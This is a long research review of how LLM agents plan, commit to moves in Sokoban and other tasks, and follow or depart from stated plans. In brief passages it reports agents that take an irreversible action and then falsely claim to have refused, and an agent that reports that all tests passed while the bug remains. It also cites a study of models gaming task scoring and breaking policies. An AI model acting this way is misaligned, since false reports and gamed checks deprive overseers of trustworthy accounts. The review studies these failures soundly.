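A solver would also show whether the agent noticed that it had made the puzzle unsolvable. An agent that noticed would stop and report it. Agents seem unlikely to do this often, since the systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised only 32 times in 360 runs that a task was impossible from the start.

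### How many moves to commit to at once

An agent that carries out several moves before looking again saves time but can't react in between. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to choose how many moves to make before looking again. The model proposes eight moves, then decides whether to carry out the first one, two, four or all eight before it sees the board again. Each round of proposing and moving counts as one decision, and the model gets six decisions in Sokoban.

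One of their puzzles shows the danger of committing too far ahead. It could be solved in ten moves. A version of the model that always committed to four moves at a time chose left, left, left, up. After the first two, the player was directly below a box and could have pushed it up towards its goal. The third move pushed another box into a corner, and the fourth ran into a wall. The model didn't see the result until after all four moves, and it used its remaining five decisions on an unsolvable board. The adaptive version made the risky push as a single move, looked at the board again and solved the puzzle in four decisions.

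Across the whole test, the adaptive model solved 35.9% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 32.8% for the best fixed length. All the Sokoban scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there were 64 puzzles and that the adaptive model solved only two more. It also made fewer moves per puzzle, 30.1 compared with 40.4.

The model committed to more moves at a time in Sokoban, where some moves can't be undone, than in a sliding-tile puzzle, where every move is reversible. It chose eight moves in 62% of its decisions in Sokoban and in 11% in the sliding puzzle. The best fixed number of moves per decision was eight in Sokoban and three in the sliding puzzle.

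The limit on decisions probably explains much of this. With six decisions, an agent that checks the board after every move can make only six moves, too few for the ten-move puzzle above. The sliding puzzle allowed 15 decisions. So the experiment shows that short commitments used too many decisions in Sokoban, but it doesn't show that long ones are safe there.

The same problem affects the results for larger models, which Li and colleagues prompted without extra training. The table shows the share of Sokoban puzzles each model solved.

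| Model | 1 move at a time | 2 moves | 4 moves | 8 moves | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 17.2% | 32.8% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 12.5% | 26.6% | 31.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 6.3% | 17.2% | 18.8% | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gained 14 percentage points by choosing for itself, which is some evidence that it can judge when to look again, but Claude Sonnet 5 did worse. Li and colleagues ran the three proprietary models (all but Gemma) at low reasoning effort, so these aren't those models' best possible scores.

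GPT-5.6 Terra also did far worse on the sliding puzzles, where moves can be undone, solving at most 6.3% of them at any setting. Being able to undo a move doesn't help much if the agent can't tell whether the move brought it closer to the goal, which is hard to judge from a half-solved sliding puzzle.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* did not penalize models for looking at the board, so its results are better evidence about commitment. On four-box puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32% when it saw the board after every move, 20% when it saw it after every five, and 21% when it saw only the starting board. Feedback after every move therefore helped, but the model still failed about two thirds of the puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 3% with feedback after every move and 13% with none, which is hard to explain whether or not models plan ahead.

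Committing to long action sequences also lowers success when there are no dead ends. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested models in mazes with keys, doors and switches, where no single wrong turn or decoy can make the goal unreachable. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B together solved 27 of 45 trial runs when they chose one action at a time, 20 when they planned several steps per turn and 11 when they wrote the whole sequence at once. Some of the harm from long action sequences in Sokoban must therefore come from ordinary errors that build up between observations.

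In two puzzles, Li and colleagues found that long sequences of moves stayed on a shortest path less often than the accuracy of single moves would predict if mistakes were independent. Once the model tracks the board incorrectly, its later moves are probably wrong too.

### Three reasons for the same bad push

Suppose an agent pushes the box down in the small puzzle above. It may have understood the board and the rules but never considered what it could do after the push. It may have misunderstood the rules and believed it could pull the box out again. Or it may have lost track of the board and thought the box was one square further right, where pushing it down would have been safe.

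All three agents produce the same trajectory, but only the first lacks foresight. The player in Li and colleagues' study that moved left once too often seems to have had a sensible plan and miscounted. Miscounting was probably also the problem in Monti and colleagues' corridors, which have no dead ends.

Experimenters can separate the causes by supplying what the agent might be missing. If an accurate description of the board prevents the bad push, the agent had probably lost track of the board's state. If correcting its beliefs about the rules prevents the push, the agent had misunderstood the rules. If it makes the push even with both, it most likely didn't compare the alternatives.

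Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, did something close to the first two with small models trained on Sokoban by reinforcement learning. In one version, they added the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to the text of the board. In another, they also trained the models to describe the board and predict the next state before the reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of puzzles solved.

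| Model | Ordinary training | Coordinates added | Coordinates and prediction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 20.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.2% | 31.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.6% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.4% | 26.2% | 49.7% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained most from the coordinates, which means much of its trouble was in reading the board. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse with coordinates alone and needed the training in prediction. GPT-OSS 20B, with no extra training, rose from 45.8% to 55.1% when the prompt included coordinates. An agent that predicts the next state better can also look ahead better, so the last column doesn't separate the effect of a wrong model from that of a lack of lookahead.

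An agent can also fail because it gets the rules wrong, even when it has the complete map. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to find a path between two rooms on an 8×8 grid. With only the instructions, 16% of its plans obeyed the rules and none reached the goal. They then found the first faulty step in the model's attempts at 60 practice problems and added short corrections to the prompt, such as the list of legal moves from a particular square. With these corrections, 89% of its plans obeyed the rules, and all of those reached the goal.

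So the model had little trouble finding the way once it stopped walking through walls. But some of the corrections in the grid tasks were for legal moves that lengthened the route, so the prompt also taught the model something about choosing among legal moves.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* provides the clearest test of how agents choose moves. Its 14-billion-parameter model proposes a move, generates a picture of the resulting board and uses the picture to choose the next move. After training on two-box puzzles, it solved 40% of four-box puzzles while seeing the real board only once every five moves. The researchers then replaced its generated pictures with accurate ones. If wrong predictions had caused its failures, its score should have risen sharply.

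The same change raised success from 37% to 81% in Pac-Man, but only to 43% in Sokoban. The main problem in Pac-Man was therefore the model's poor predictions, whereas in Sokoban it usually predicted the board well enough and still chose bad moves. This version of the model followed a single line of moves, so it had no practice abandoning one that ended badly.

Training the model to compare two complete plans raised its score on two-box Deadlock puzzles from 22% to 60%, but its score on four-box puzzles fell from 27% to 24%. Comparing two plans may not be enough when there are many ways to go wrong.

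Further reinforcement learning, with a reward only for solving the puzzle, led the model to consider a second plan only when the first had failed. Before this training, the first plan had failed in 32% of the cases where the model considered a second. A version that learned to try out individual moves also did more of its checking at points where a wrong push would make the puzzle unsolvable. These results support the view that training can teach a model both to look ahead and where to do it.

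The same experiment gives less support to the idea that training can build foresight into step scores. A version that chose moves without predicting their results improved from almost nothing to about 15% on its training puzzles, but stayed near zero on the Deadlock and Structural Fork puzzles. It had only 200 training steps, and a larger model or longer training might have done better.

Giving an agent a simulator is another way to remove wrong predictions as a cause of dead ends, provided that the agent uses it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let Sokoban agents test moves in a simulator before making them, and found that they failed to use it for foresight. The prompt told the agents to use the simulator when they were uncertain about a move's effect, which doesn't help an agent that confidently pushes a box into a corner.

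### Dead ends outside puzzles

Whether an agent can undo an action depends on the situation as well as the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always restore by deleting the latest text, from the outside world, which it can restore only after some actions. The paper sorts tools by how reversible their effects are and scores each task between 0 and 1 based on its tools. This is useful, but the same Sokoban move can be harmless in the middle of a room and make the puzzle unsolvable beside a corner, and deleting a file is a minor mistake if a copy exists.

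A travel booking can lead to the same kind of dead end as the bad push. Suppose an agent has €1,000 to book a flight and hotel for someone attending a Monday meeting. The hotel costs €160 a night, and a flight costs €550 on Friday or €600 on Saturday. The Friday flight requires three hotel nights, for a total of €1,030, while the Saturday flight requires two, for a total of €920. If the agent buys the cheaper ticket before it sees the hotel prices, it can correct the mistake if the airline gives refunds. Otherwise, it can't complete the trip within the budget, even though nothing looked wrong when it bought the ticket.

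Li and colleagues observed such a dead end in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. The agent had to find out whether an apricot conducts electricity and put it in the matching box, and a wrong answer would end the game. In a single batch of commands, it tried to build a circuit, looked at the light bulb and put the apricot in the box for conductors. All five attempts to connect the circuit failed and the bulb was off, but the agent had already committed to an answer. It had used only three of its 18 decisions, so the limit had not forced it to hurry. It could have avoided the mistake by checking the results before answering, without having to predict them.

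The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists acting too early, without enough information, among the main ways agents fail. It notes that operating on the wrong file can cause irreversible damage, unlike a false statement in a text. An agent that deletes the wrong file may have planned carefully but misidentified the file.

Sometimes an agent recognises the problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. If the warning signs were visible beforehand, such an agent failed to use knowledge it already had, but if they appeared only in the action's result, it may have had no way of knowing.

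Loops look like dead ends but are a different kind of failure. The goal stays within reach and the agent could leave at any moment, so a loop becomes a dead end only when the steps run out. According to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025), GPT-4 often entered the same search phrase on a test website repeatedly until it ran out of steps. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports two runs in which a newer model, a Qwen3.6-35B agent, queried the same channel several hundred times in one step.

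An agent can escape a loop without foresight if it notices that its last action changed nothing. Guruprasad and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 was bad at this when it navigated a maze using only pictures. In its failed runs, 91% of the last 30 actions were attempts to walk into a wall. It also typically wrote less reasoning after a move that changed nothing (234 tokens) than after one that made progress (579).

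Those failures probably came more from misreading the maze than from poor planning. In the trial runs, removing the text description of the current state cut the number of solved mazes from 27 to 5, while explaining how every mechanism worked made almost no difference. An agent that improvises has to see its situation accurately, which these agents often couldn't do.

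## Whether agents carry out the plans they state

Many agents write a plan before they act, and readers of the trajectory tend to treat that plan as a record of what the agent intends. The four views of agents differ on how closely the actions should follow the plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues' account implies that agents draw both their plans and their actions from recipes in the training data. An agent's actions should therefore match a standard plan but differ from an unusual one that somebody gives it. On the greedy view, the plan is just one part of the context the agent uses to score its next action. The plan's influence should fade as error messages and file contents accumulate, and repeating the plan should help. If training teaches agents to plan, most of their departures from a plan should improve the result. Suchman's idea of plans as resources predicts many departures that do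 little harm.

### How often agents keep to their own plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each model first chose one of the paper's four types of plan and wrote a plan for the task. The same model then ran in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its prompt, but nothing forced it to follow the plan.

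A program compared each plan with the actions that followed. It ignored plan text that didn't describe an action and counted the plan as carried out only if it could match every remaining step to the agent's actions in the stated order. Extra actions in between were allowed. In one household task, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it picked up a mug, then did the rest in order.

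The table shows the percentage of trajectories that kept the plan on ALFWorld, on two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

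The paper reports that, outside WebArena, 22% to 45% of trajectories keep the declared structure. But Gemma 4 kept only 12.1% of its plans on SWE-bench, one of the three benchmarks that range covers. Across all four benchmarks, the rates in the paper's table run from 12.1% to 67.9%. The paper is also inconsistent about WebArena, where the text gives average plan lengths of 3.3 to 3.8 steps and rates of about 66% to 69%, but the table gives 5.1 to 6.7 steps and rates as low as 42.2%.

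Agents carried out longer plans in full less often. Oota and colleagues describe this as a growing failure to preserve structure, but any test that requires every step gets harder as steps are added. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 carried out 31.5% of its four- and five-step plans in full. If every step were equally likely to be carried out, that would correspond to about 77% per step, and Qwen3.6 would carry out about 10% of nine-step plans in full. The next table shows Qwen3.6's actual percentages, with the percentages expected from a constant rate in brackets.

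| Benchmark | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 31.5 | 17.9 (19) | 8.6 (10) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.3 | 13.6 (11) | 5.9 (5) |
| ALFWorld | 36.5 | 9.5 (23) | 1.2 (13) |
| WebArena | 59.1 | 39.7 (47) | 18.4 (35) |

On Mind2Web and SWE-bench, a constant chance of missing each step accounted for nearly all of the decline. On ALFWorld and WebArena, the rate fell faster than a constant chance would predict, as it would if the plan's influence faded. But each run had a limit of 24 actions, and agents probably write longer plans for harder tasks, which could also explain the faster drop.

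### How good the measurement is

Two people independently judged whether each of 100 of the ALFWorld trajectories kept to its plan. They agreed on 71, compared with about 55 expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. The program is therefore no worse than a person at this task, but people aren't good at it, so the percentages in the tables are rough.

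The definition of keeping a plan is also strict. DeepSeek-V4 chose a sequential plan, which may change after each result, for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. The program still compared the actions with the original steps, so an agent that revised its plan as a sequential plan allows could count as having broken it.

### Holding an agent to its plan

Oota and colleagues also wrote a separate control program for each type of plan to enforce its structure. The best on ALFWorld was a search program, which carries out three or four candidate plans from a fresh start and has a judge pick one. It raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 48% to 92%. Extra attempts explain a small part of that gain, since three ordinary ReAct runs with the same judge reached 53%, compared with 44% for a single run. They explain more on SWE-bench, where Qwen3.6 repaired 22% of the bugs with a plan in its prompt, 33%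 with the best control program and 30% with three ordinary runs and a judge.

The program for predefined plans is more informative about fidelity, because it makes one attempt and never changes the plan. It raised Gemma 4's success on ALFWorld from 15% to 52%, which suggests that many of Gemma's failures came from departing from its plan. Qwen3.6 gained only one percentage point there. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 did worse when the program held it to a fixed plan, succeeding 37% of the time compared with 47%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of following a plan, because the agents in the ReAct loop chose their own type of plan, so the plans also differed between the two conditions. Still, the effect of departing from a plan depends on the model and the task.

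### Plans that somebody else wrote

A plan written by the agent itself will usually resemble what the agent would have done anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the agent is following it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, avoided this problem by putting the plan in the prompt and changing it. They analysed 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software, running GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch.

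Their compliance score combines three fractions:

```
PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the trajectory. Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and trajectory combined, so it falls when the agent enters a phase the plan doesn't include.

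In one example, the agent read files for three steps, changed the code and submitted its work. It carried out two of the plan's four phases, so coverage is 0.5. Those two were in the right order, so order is 2/4, and the agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The score is the cube root of the product of these three numbers, or 0.63. An agent that carried out all four phases but wrote its test before looking at the code would get 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, giving a score of 0.91.

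The formula counts a missing phase twice, in coverage and in order, yet an agent that skips half the plan still scores 0.63. It also uses only the first appearance of each phase, so an agent can visit all four early and then wander for fifty steps without lowering its score. Its advantage is that the phases are easy to recognise. Two of the researchers and the program that labels the phases agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions.

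With no plan in the prompt, the agents used workflows they had learned in training. Devstral-small mostly went through the four standard phases, and so did GPT-5 mini, but it often skipped reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code, changed it and stopped. All four repaired fewer bugs, though the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. A match between an agent's actions and a standard plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent is following the plan.

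DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, yet its performance fell the most when the researchers removed the plan. Liu and colleagues think a plan can focus an agent's reasoning even when the agent doesn't carry out the steps.

The researchers also tested incomplete plans. When the plan omitted only the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan, and they repaired notably fewer. The plan therefore changed their behavior, even suppressing a useful habit. Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than none. This fits poorly with the idea that a plan is only one resource among several, since an agent weighing the plan against the situation should have noticed that a test would help. DeepSeek-R1's losses are harder to interpret, because it wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 of its runs with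 this plan.

Another version of the plan put the patch before the reproduction test. Devstral-small's successful runs scored 0.99 for coverage and 0.75 for order. An agent that performs all four phases in the old order gets exactly that order score under the new plan, and the trajectories show that Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching, as the new plan required, but it had also tended to do so without a plan. Its success rate barely changed, from 38.3% to 38%, on the bugs where repeated runs gave consistent results. Both models behaved much as they would have without the new instruction, as the retrieval view predicts.

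Finally, the researchers repeated the standard plan in the prompt every five steps. All four models repaired more bugs, which supports the greedy view's prediction that a plan loses influence as the context grows. But compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders may have helped the other models in ways the compliance score doesn't measure, since Liu and colleagues report that reminders kept agents from exploring unrelated directories.

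None of these four models is among the strongest today. Models may also have seen many of the SWE-bench Verified bugs in training. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, which reduces that risk, compliance was 13% lower on average.

### Revision and drift

An agent may depart from its plan because it has learned something or because it has lost track of its task. Suppose the plan for migrating the shop's database is to fill the new column with lira, and the agent finds some orders in euros. Changing that step is revision. If the agent instead stops to repair an unrelated failing test and never returns to delete the temporary copy, it has drifted. A departure counts as revision when something the agent observed gives a reason for it and the purpose of the abandoned step is still served.

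By this standard, GPT-5 mini's habit of skipping the reproduction phase looks sensible, because it did so mainly on easy problems, where the bug report often contains enough to find the fault. It followed the plan more closely on hard problems. Following the plan could also prevent a repair, since each model consistently repaired some bugs only when it had no plan, from 4 bugs for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3 to 16 for Devstral-small. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test, which the agent then kept changing the code to pass. They warn, however, that the models may have remembered some of the correct repairs.

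*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), based on trajectories of three repair agents, similarly distinguishes between leaving a promising path, which can mislead an agent, and leaving an unproductive loop, which lets it explore. One of the three, RepairAgent, wrote at one step that all the tests had passed and at the next that the bug was still there. It ran on GPT-3.5, and such contradictions were rare in the other two agents.

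Both kinds of departure can occur in one run. In an example from Oota and colleagues, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. Its plan listed two places to look, the fridge and the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then took a tomato from the countertop, as the second path allowed. It spent the next 16 actions opening, closing, using and examining the microwave and the tomato, and never reached the garbage can.

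Restating an agent's plan in the prompt is one way to tell whether the agent lost track of the plan or had a reason to depart from it. An agent that lost track should return to the plan, while one with a reason should continue to depart from it and be able to explain why.

### From reasoning to decision to action

Plans concern actions many steps away, but researchers have also studied whether agents carry out a decision they state immediately before acting. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play Texas Hold'em poker and state each decision on a labelled line before making their move. The stated decision and the actual move differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

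When Wang instead used a program to extract the decision from the models' ordinary prose, the mismatch for the first two models appeared to be 26% and 22%. The prose often mentioned several options, and the program picked the wrong one. In other studies that match free-text plans to actions, including the one by Oota and colleagues, part of the apparent gap could also come from the matching.

The agents were less reliable at turning their reasoning into decisions. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning when 16.7% would have justified staying in. It correctly restated the rule to raise if its chance exceeded the required one by more than five points, but then only called, on the grounds that its hand was marginal. Such misapplied rules made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. All but one of Haiku's 218 such errors were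 too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically halved their rate, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

Errors from poor arithmetic should have gone in both directions. Something other than the stated rule was influencing the choice, and the reasoning text didn't describe it as an exception to the rule.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent settles on its next move. The researchers had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b cross a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. The researchers interrupted this reasoning at thousands of points and made the model choose at once. Early in its reasoning, the model assigned a 35% probability to the move it eventually made, compared with 25% for a random guess. By the last quarter, this had risen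 to 92%.

The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the text committed to a move. The preference had settled before that point in all but one of these decisions, typically 523 tokens earlier. Much of the later reasoning may therefore justify a choice that the model has already made.

The reasoning a model writes can affect its move. In a study by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's forced move followed the inserted text. They also report three cases in which the model walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The model had no record of its earlier moves, so the experiment tests only single choices, not longer plans.

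*Breaking the Chain* (2026) comes closer to the ideal experiment for plans. A model produces a structured intermediate result, and the researchers then change it in a way that determines what the new answer should be. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the intermediate result. Stronger instructions did little to make models follow the altered structure, but giving them tools helped substantially. This fits Oota and colleagues' approach of having a program enforce the plan.

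### Whether models can predict what they will do

A model could also write an accurate plan because it knows its own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this self-knowledge with nine sets of tests for behaviours such as giving in to pushback, exploiting flaws in a task's scoring and breaking a company's policies. The study asked 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, how often they would show a given behaviour in each situation, then compared their answers with what they did.

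The correlation between models' predictions of their own behaviour and their actual behaviour was only 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same model about capable AI agents in general gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

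A written plan may have the same source. "First I will reproduce the bug" may describe what competent engineers do and be only weak evidence that the model will do so. But the predictions weren't in the model's context when it took the tests, so they couldn't influence what it did. A plan in an agent's prompt can influence what the agent does, as Liu and colleagues' experiment with incomplete plans showed.

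*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes tests in which a model predicts its own output. In one, it predicts the first, second or third word of its answer. In another, it predicts which way it will decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. Experimenters could similarly ask an agent, before a database migration, which table it will change first and whether it will make a copy, then run it several times without showing it the prediction. If the agent predicted its own runs better than a different model could, it would know something about its coming actions beyond how agents generally behave.

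### What a broken plan reveals about intention

An agent that departs from its written plan isn't using the plan as a program, but it may still have an intention. The plan may have stated the intention poorly, or the agent may have replaced the plan. For example, an agent that writes a better plan in a thought at step 12 and follows it to the end fails Oota and colleagues' test, which considers only the first plan. Only departures without a reason count against the agent having an intention in Bratman's sense, and neither of the two large studies separates those from departures with a reason.

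Devstral-small's behavior is ambiguous for the same reason. It kept to its own sequence despite an explicit instruction to adopt the new order, as an agent with a firm intention would, but a trained habit would produce the same trajectories.

A high score also does not establish an intention if the plan is familiar. The plan would have to contain something the agent could not get from training or the situation. In the migration, the experimenters could let the agent write its list and then, before it copies the orders table, replace the name it chose for the copy with an arbitrary word that appears only in the list. If the agent gives the copy the new name, the written plan has controlled the action.

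## Whether agents do better when they plan before acting

In Oota and colleagues' experiments, the agents had a written plan whether or not a program enforced it, so the results don't show whether planning first is better than not planning. To test that, researchers have one model do the same tasks in two ways: writing the complete sequence of actions before carrying out any of them, or choosing one action at a time and seeing its result before choosing the next.

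If agents choose each step greedily, writing out the whole sequence of actions first should help, because a model that has to write the later steps can notice that an early one blocks them. Critics of planning expect agents to do better choosing one step at a time whenever the results of their actions contain something they couldn't have known in advance.

### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, whose agents rarely checked the state before acting, ran a tightly controlled version of this comparison. They used ten tasks from each of five domains. Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms, have long been used in planning research. The researchers wrote the other two domains, which involve assigning web traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. In each domain,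 eight tasks are solvable, with shortest solutions of 2 to 63 actions, and two are unsolvable.

In the simplest server task, two servers each handle one batch of traffic, and a third batch has no server. The goal is to have all three batches on server 1 and server 2 switched off. The shortest plan is to take the batch off server 2, assign it and the third batch to server 1, and then switch off server 2. A server can be switched off only when it has no traffic, so an agent that starts by switching off server 2 breaks a rule, and its run ends.

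Four models wrote whole plans under six prompting strategies. One strategy only asked for the plan. The others asked the model to reason freely first, list subgoals, state the general constraints, correct its own draft, or search over partial plans that it scored itself (Tree of Thoughts). The same models also acted step by step under three agent designs. One was a ReAct loop, another added notes on badly formed tool calls, and the third added a critic, a separate call to the same model that could veto each action. Each combination of model and method ran on 50 tasks, for a total of 1,800 runs.

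### Why acting should cost nothing

These agents could have written a whole plan first and then carried it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, for any system that writes whole plans, an agent can score at least as well by running that system in its own reasoning and then carrying out the plan. Four read-only calls give the agent all the information the system has, which is the task overview, the objects, the rules for each action and the current state.

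The agent had enough tool calls to complete the tasks. It needs four calls to gather information, one for each action, and one to finish, so even the 63-action task takes 68 of the 189 allowed calls.

So if a model does worse when it acts, the cause must be how the agent's design presents the task, what the agent looks at, or when it commits to an action, not the environment.

### Every model did worse

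The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. ReAct was the best agent design, or tied for best, for every model.

| Model | Whole plan, simple request | Whole plan, best strategy | Step by step, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

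The simple request is a fairer baseline than the best of six strategies. Measured against it, the gaps are between 5 and 17.5 points and still all in the same direction, although ReAct used about 17 times as many tokens as the simple request.

The more elaborate methods added little. Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised its score by 20 points, but with only 40 tasks, no difference between strategies was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as the simple request and lowered success for three of the four models. The critic didn't help. It had only the information the agent already had and couldn't check the state, and because every rejected proposal used up a call, 15% of its runs on solvable tasks reached the call limit.

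The gap varied by domain. Averaged over all models and methods, success fell from 46.4% to 37.5% in Gripper, where long plans repeat a simple pattern, and from 30.2% to 7.3% in Blocksworld, where subgoals interfere with each other. This would be expected if deciding step by step hurts performance most where the order of actions matters.

### Overconfident commitment

The agents queried the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. In 58% of the runs in which an agent acted, it never queried the state. An illegal action ended 84% of the failed runs on solvable tasks.

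The researchers point out that rare checking can't be the whole explanation, because a model that writes a complete plan doesn't check anything either. They suggest that the problem was overconfident commitment, where an agent settles on an action before it has a complete plan, based on beliefs about the state that it seldom tests. They compare this to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which don't stop to reconsider.

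The evidence that the agent's beliefs go unchecked is good, but the evidence that it lacks a plan is less direct. An illegal action shows that the agent was wrong about the present state or overlooked a rule, not that it failed to look ahead. The researchers also never ran the agent described in their proof. Running it would have shown directly whether planning first closes the gap.

The agents' instructions may also have contributed, since they called for one action at a time, though they allowed thoughts about future steps. Agents that never queried the state had only the overview's summary of the starting position, so in some tasks they may have known less than the plan-writers, who received a full description.

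Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left out reasoning models because the strategies they tested were designed for models without that training. The models they used, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are now old, and each combination ran only once per task. Agents fail at their first illegal action, just as written plans fail at their first illegal step. But this rule removes the main benefit of acting, the chance to learn from an error, and the researchers accept that a milder rule would favour the agents.

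### Tasks with no solution

An agent that plans a route to its goal should sometimes find that none exists. Ten of the tasks were unsolvable, for example because the destination city had lost its only truck or a server had too little capacity for its traffic. Planning first made no real difference to whether the systems recognised this. The plan-writers did so in 9.2% of their runs and the agents in 8.3%, or 8.9% overall. Thirteen of the plan-writers' 22 correct answers came from a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. Only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks ended with a claim that the task was impossible. The systems seem to have tried to produce a plan whatever the task, as they would if they were retrieving something that looks like a plan.

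### A simulator that forgives mistakes

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld problems, with three minutes for each. The rules were much more lenient for an agent acting step by step, which could list the legal actions, see the new state after every action, and return to the start at any time. When the model wrote whole plans instead, a validator checked each one, and the model started again from scratch after a rejection.

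The agent solved 65 problems with whole plans and 68 step by step, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 87. The difference of three problems could easily be chance, because each method ran only once. Acting step by step no longer did worse than planning, but it had no clear advantage either, and it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the feedback was of limited use because it didn't tell the agent whether it was making progress. A coding agent can see that another test passes, but a Blocksworld agent has to judge for itself whether a new arrangement of blocks is any better.

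The agent also declared six problems unsolvable and stopped early. It was wrong about at least four of them, since the same model had solved those with a whole plan. An agent that can retry may take its lack of progress as evidence that no solution exists.

### Looking things up

For the many agents that mostly fetch information, the gap between the two approaches is much smaller. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared them on about 3,000 questions that a model answers by querying a knowledge graph or searching Wikipedia. One example question is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A model can write the whole plan at once: look up Google, look up Instagram, follow the link to its parent company and compare the two companies. It doesn't need to know the parent company in advance, because a later step can refer to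 "the output of step 2".

The whole-plan agent replanned only when a tool call failed to return a valid result. Both agents could make 30 tool calls and retry up to eight times after failures. Their prompts were otherwise nearly identical.

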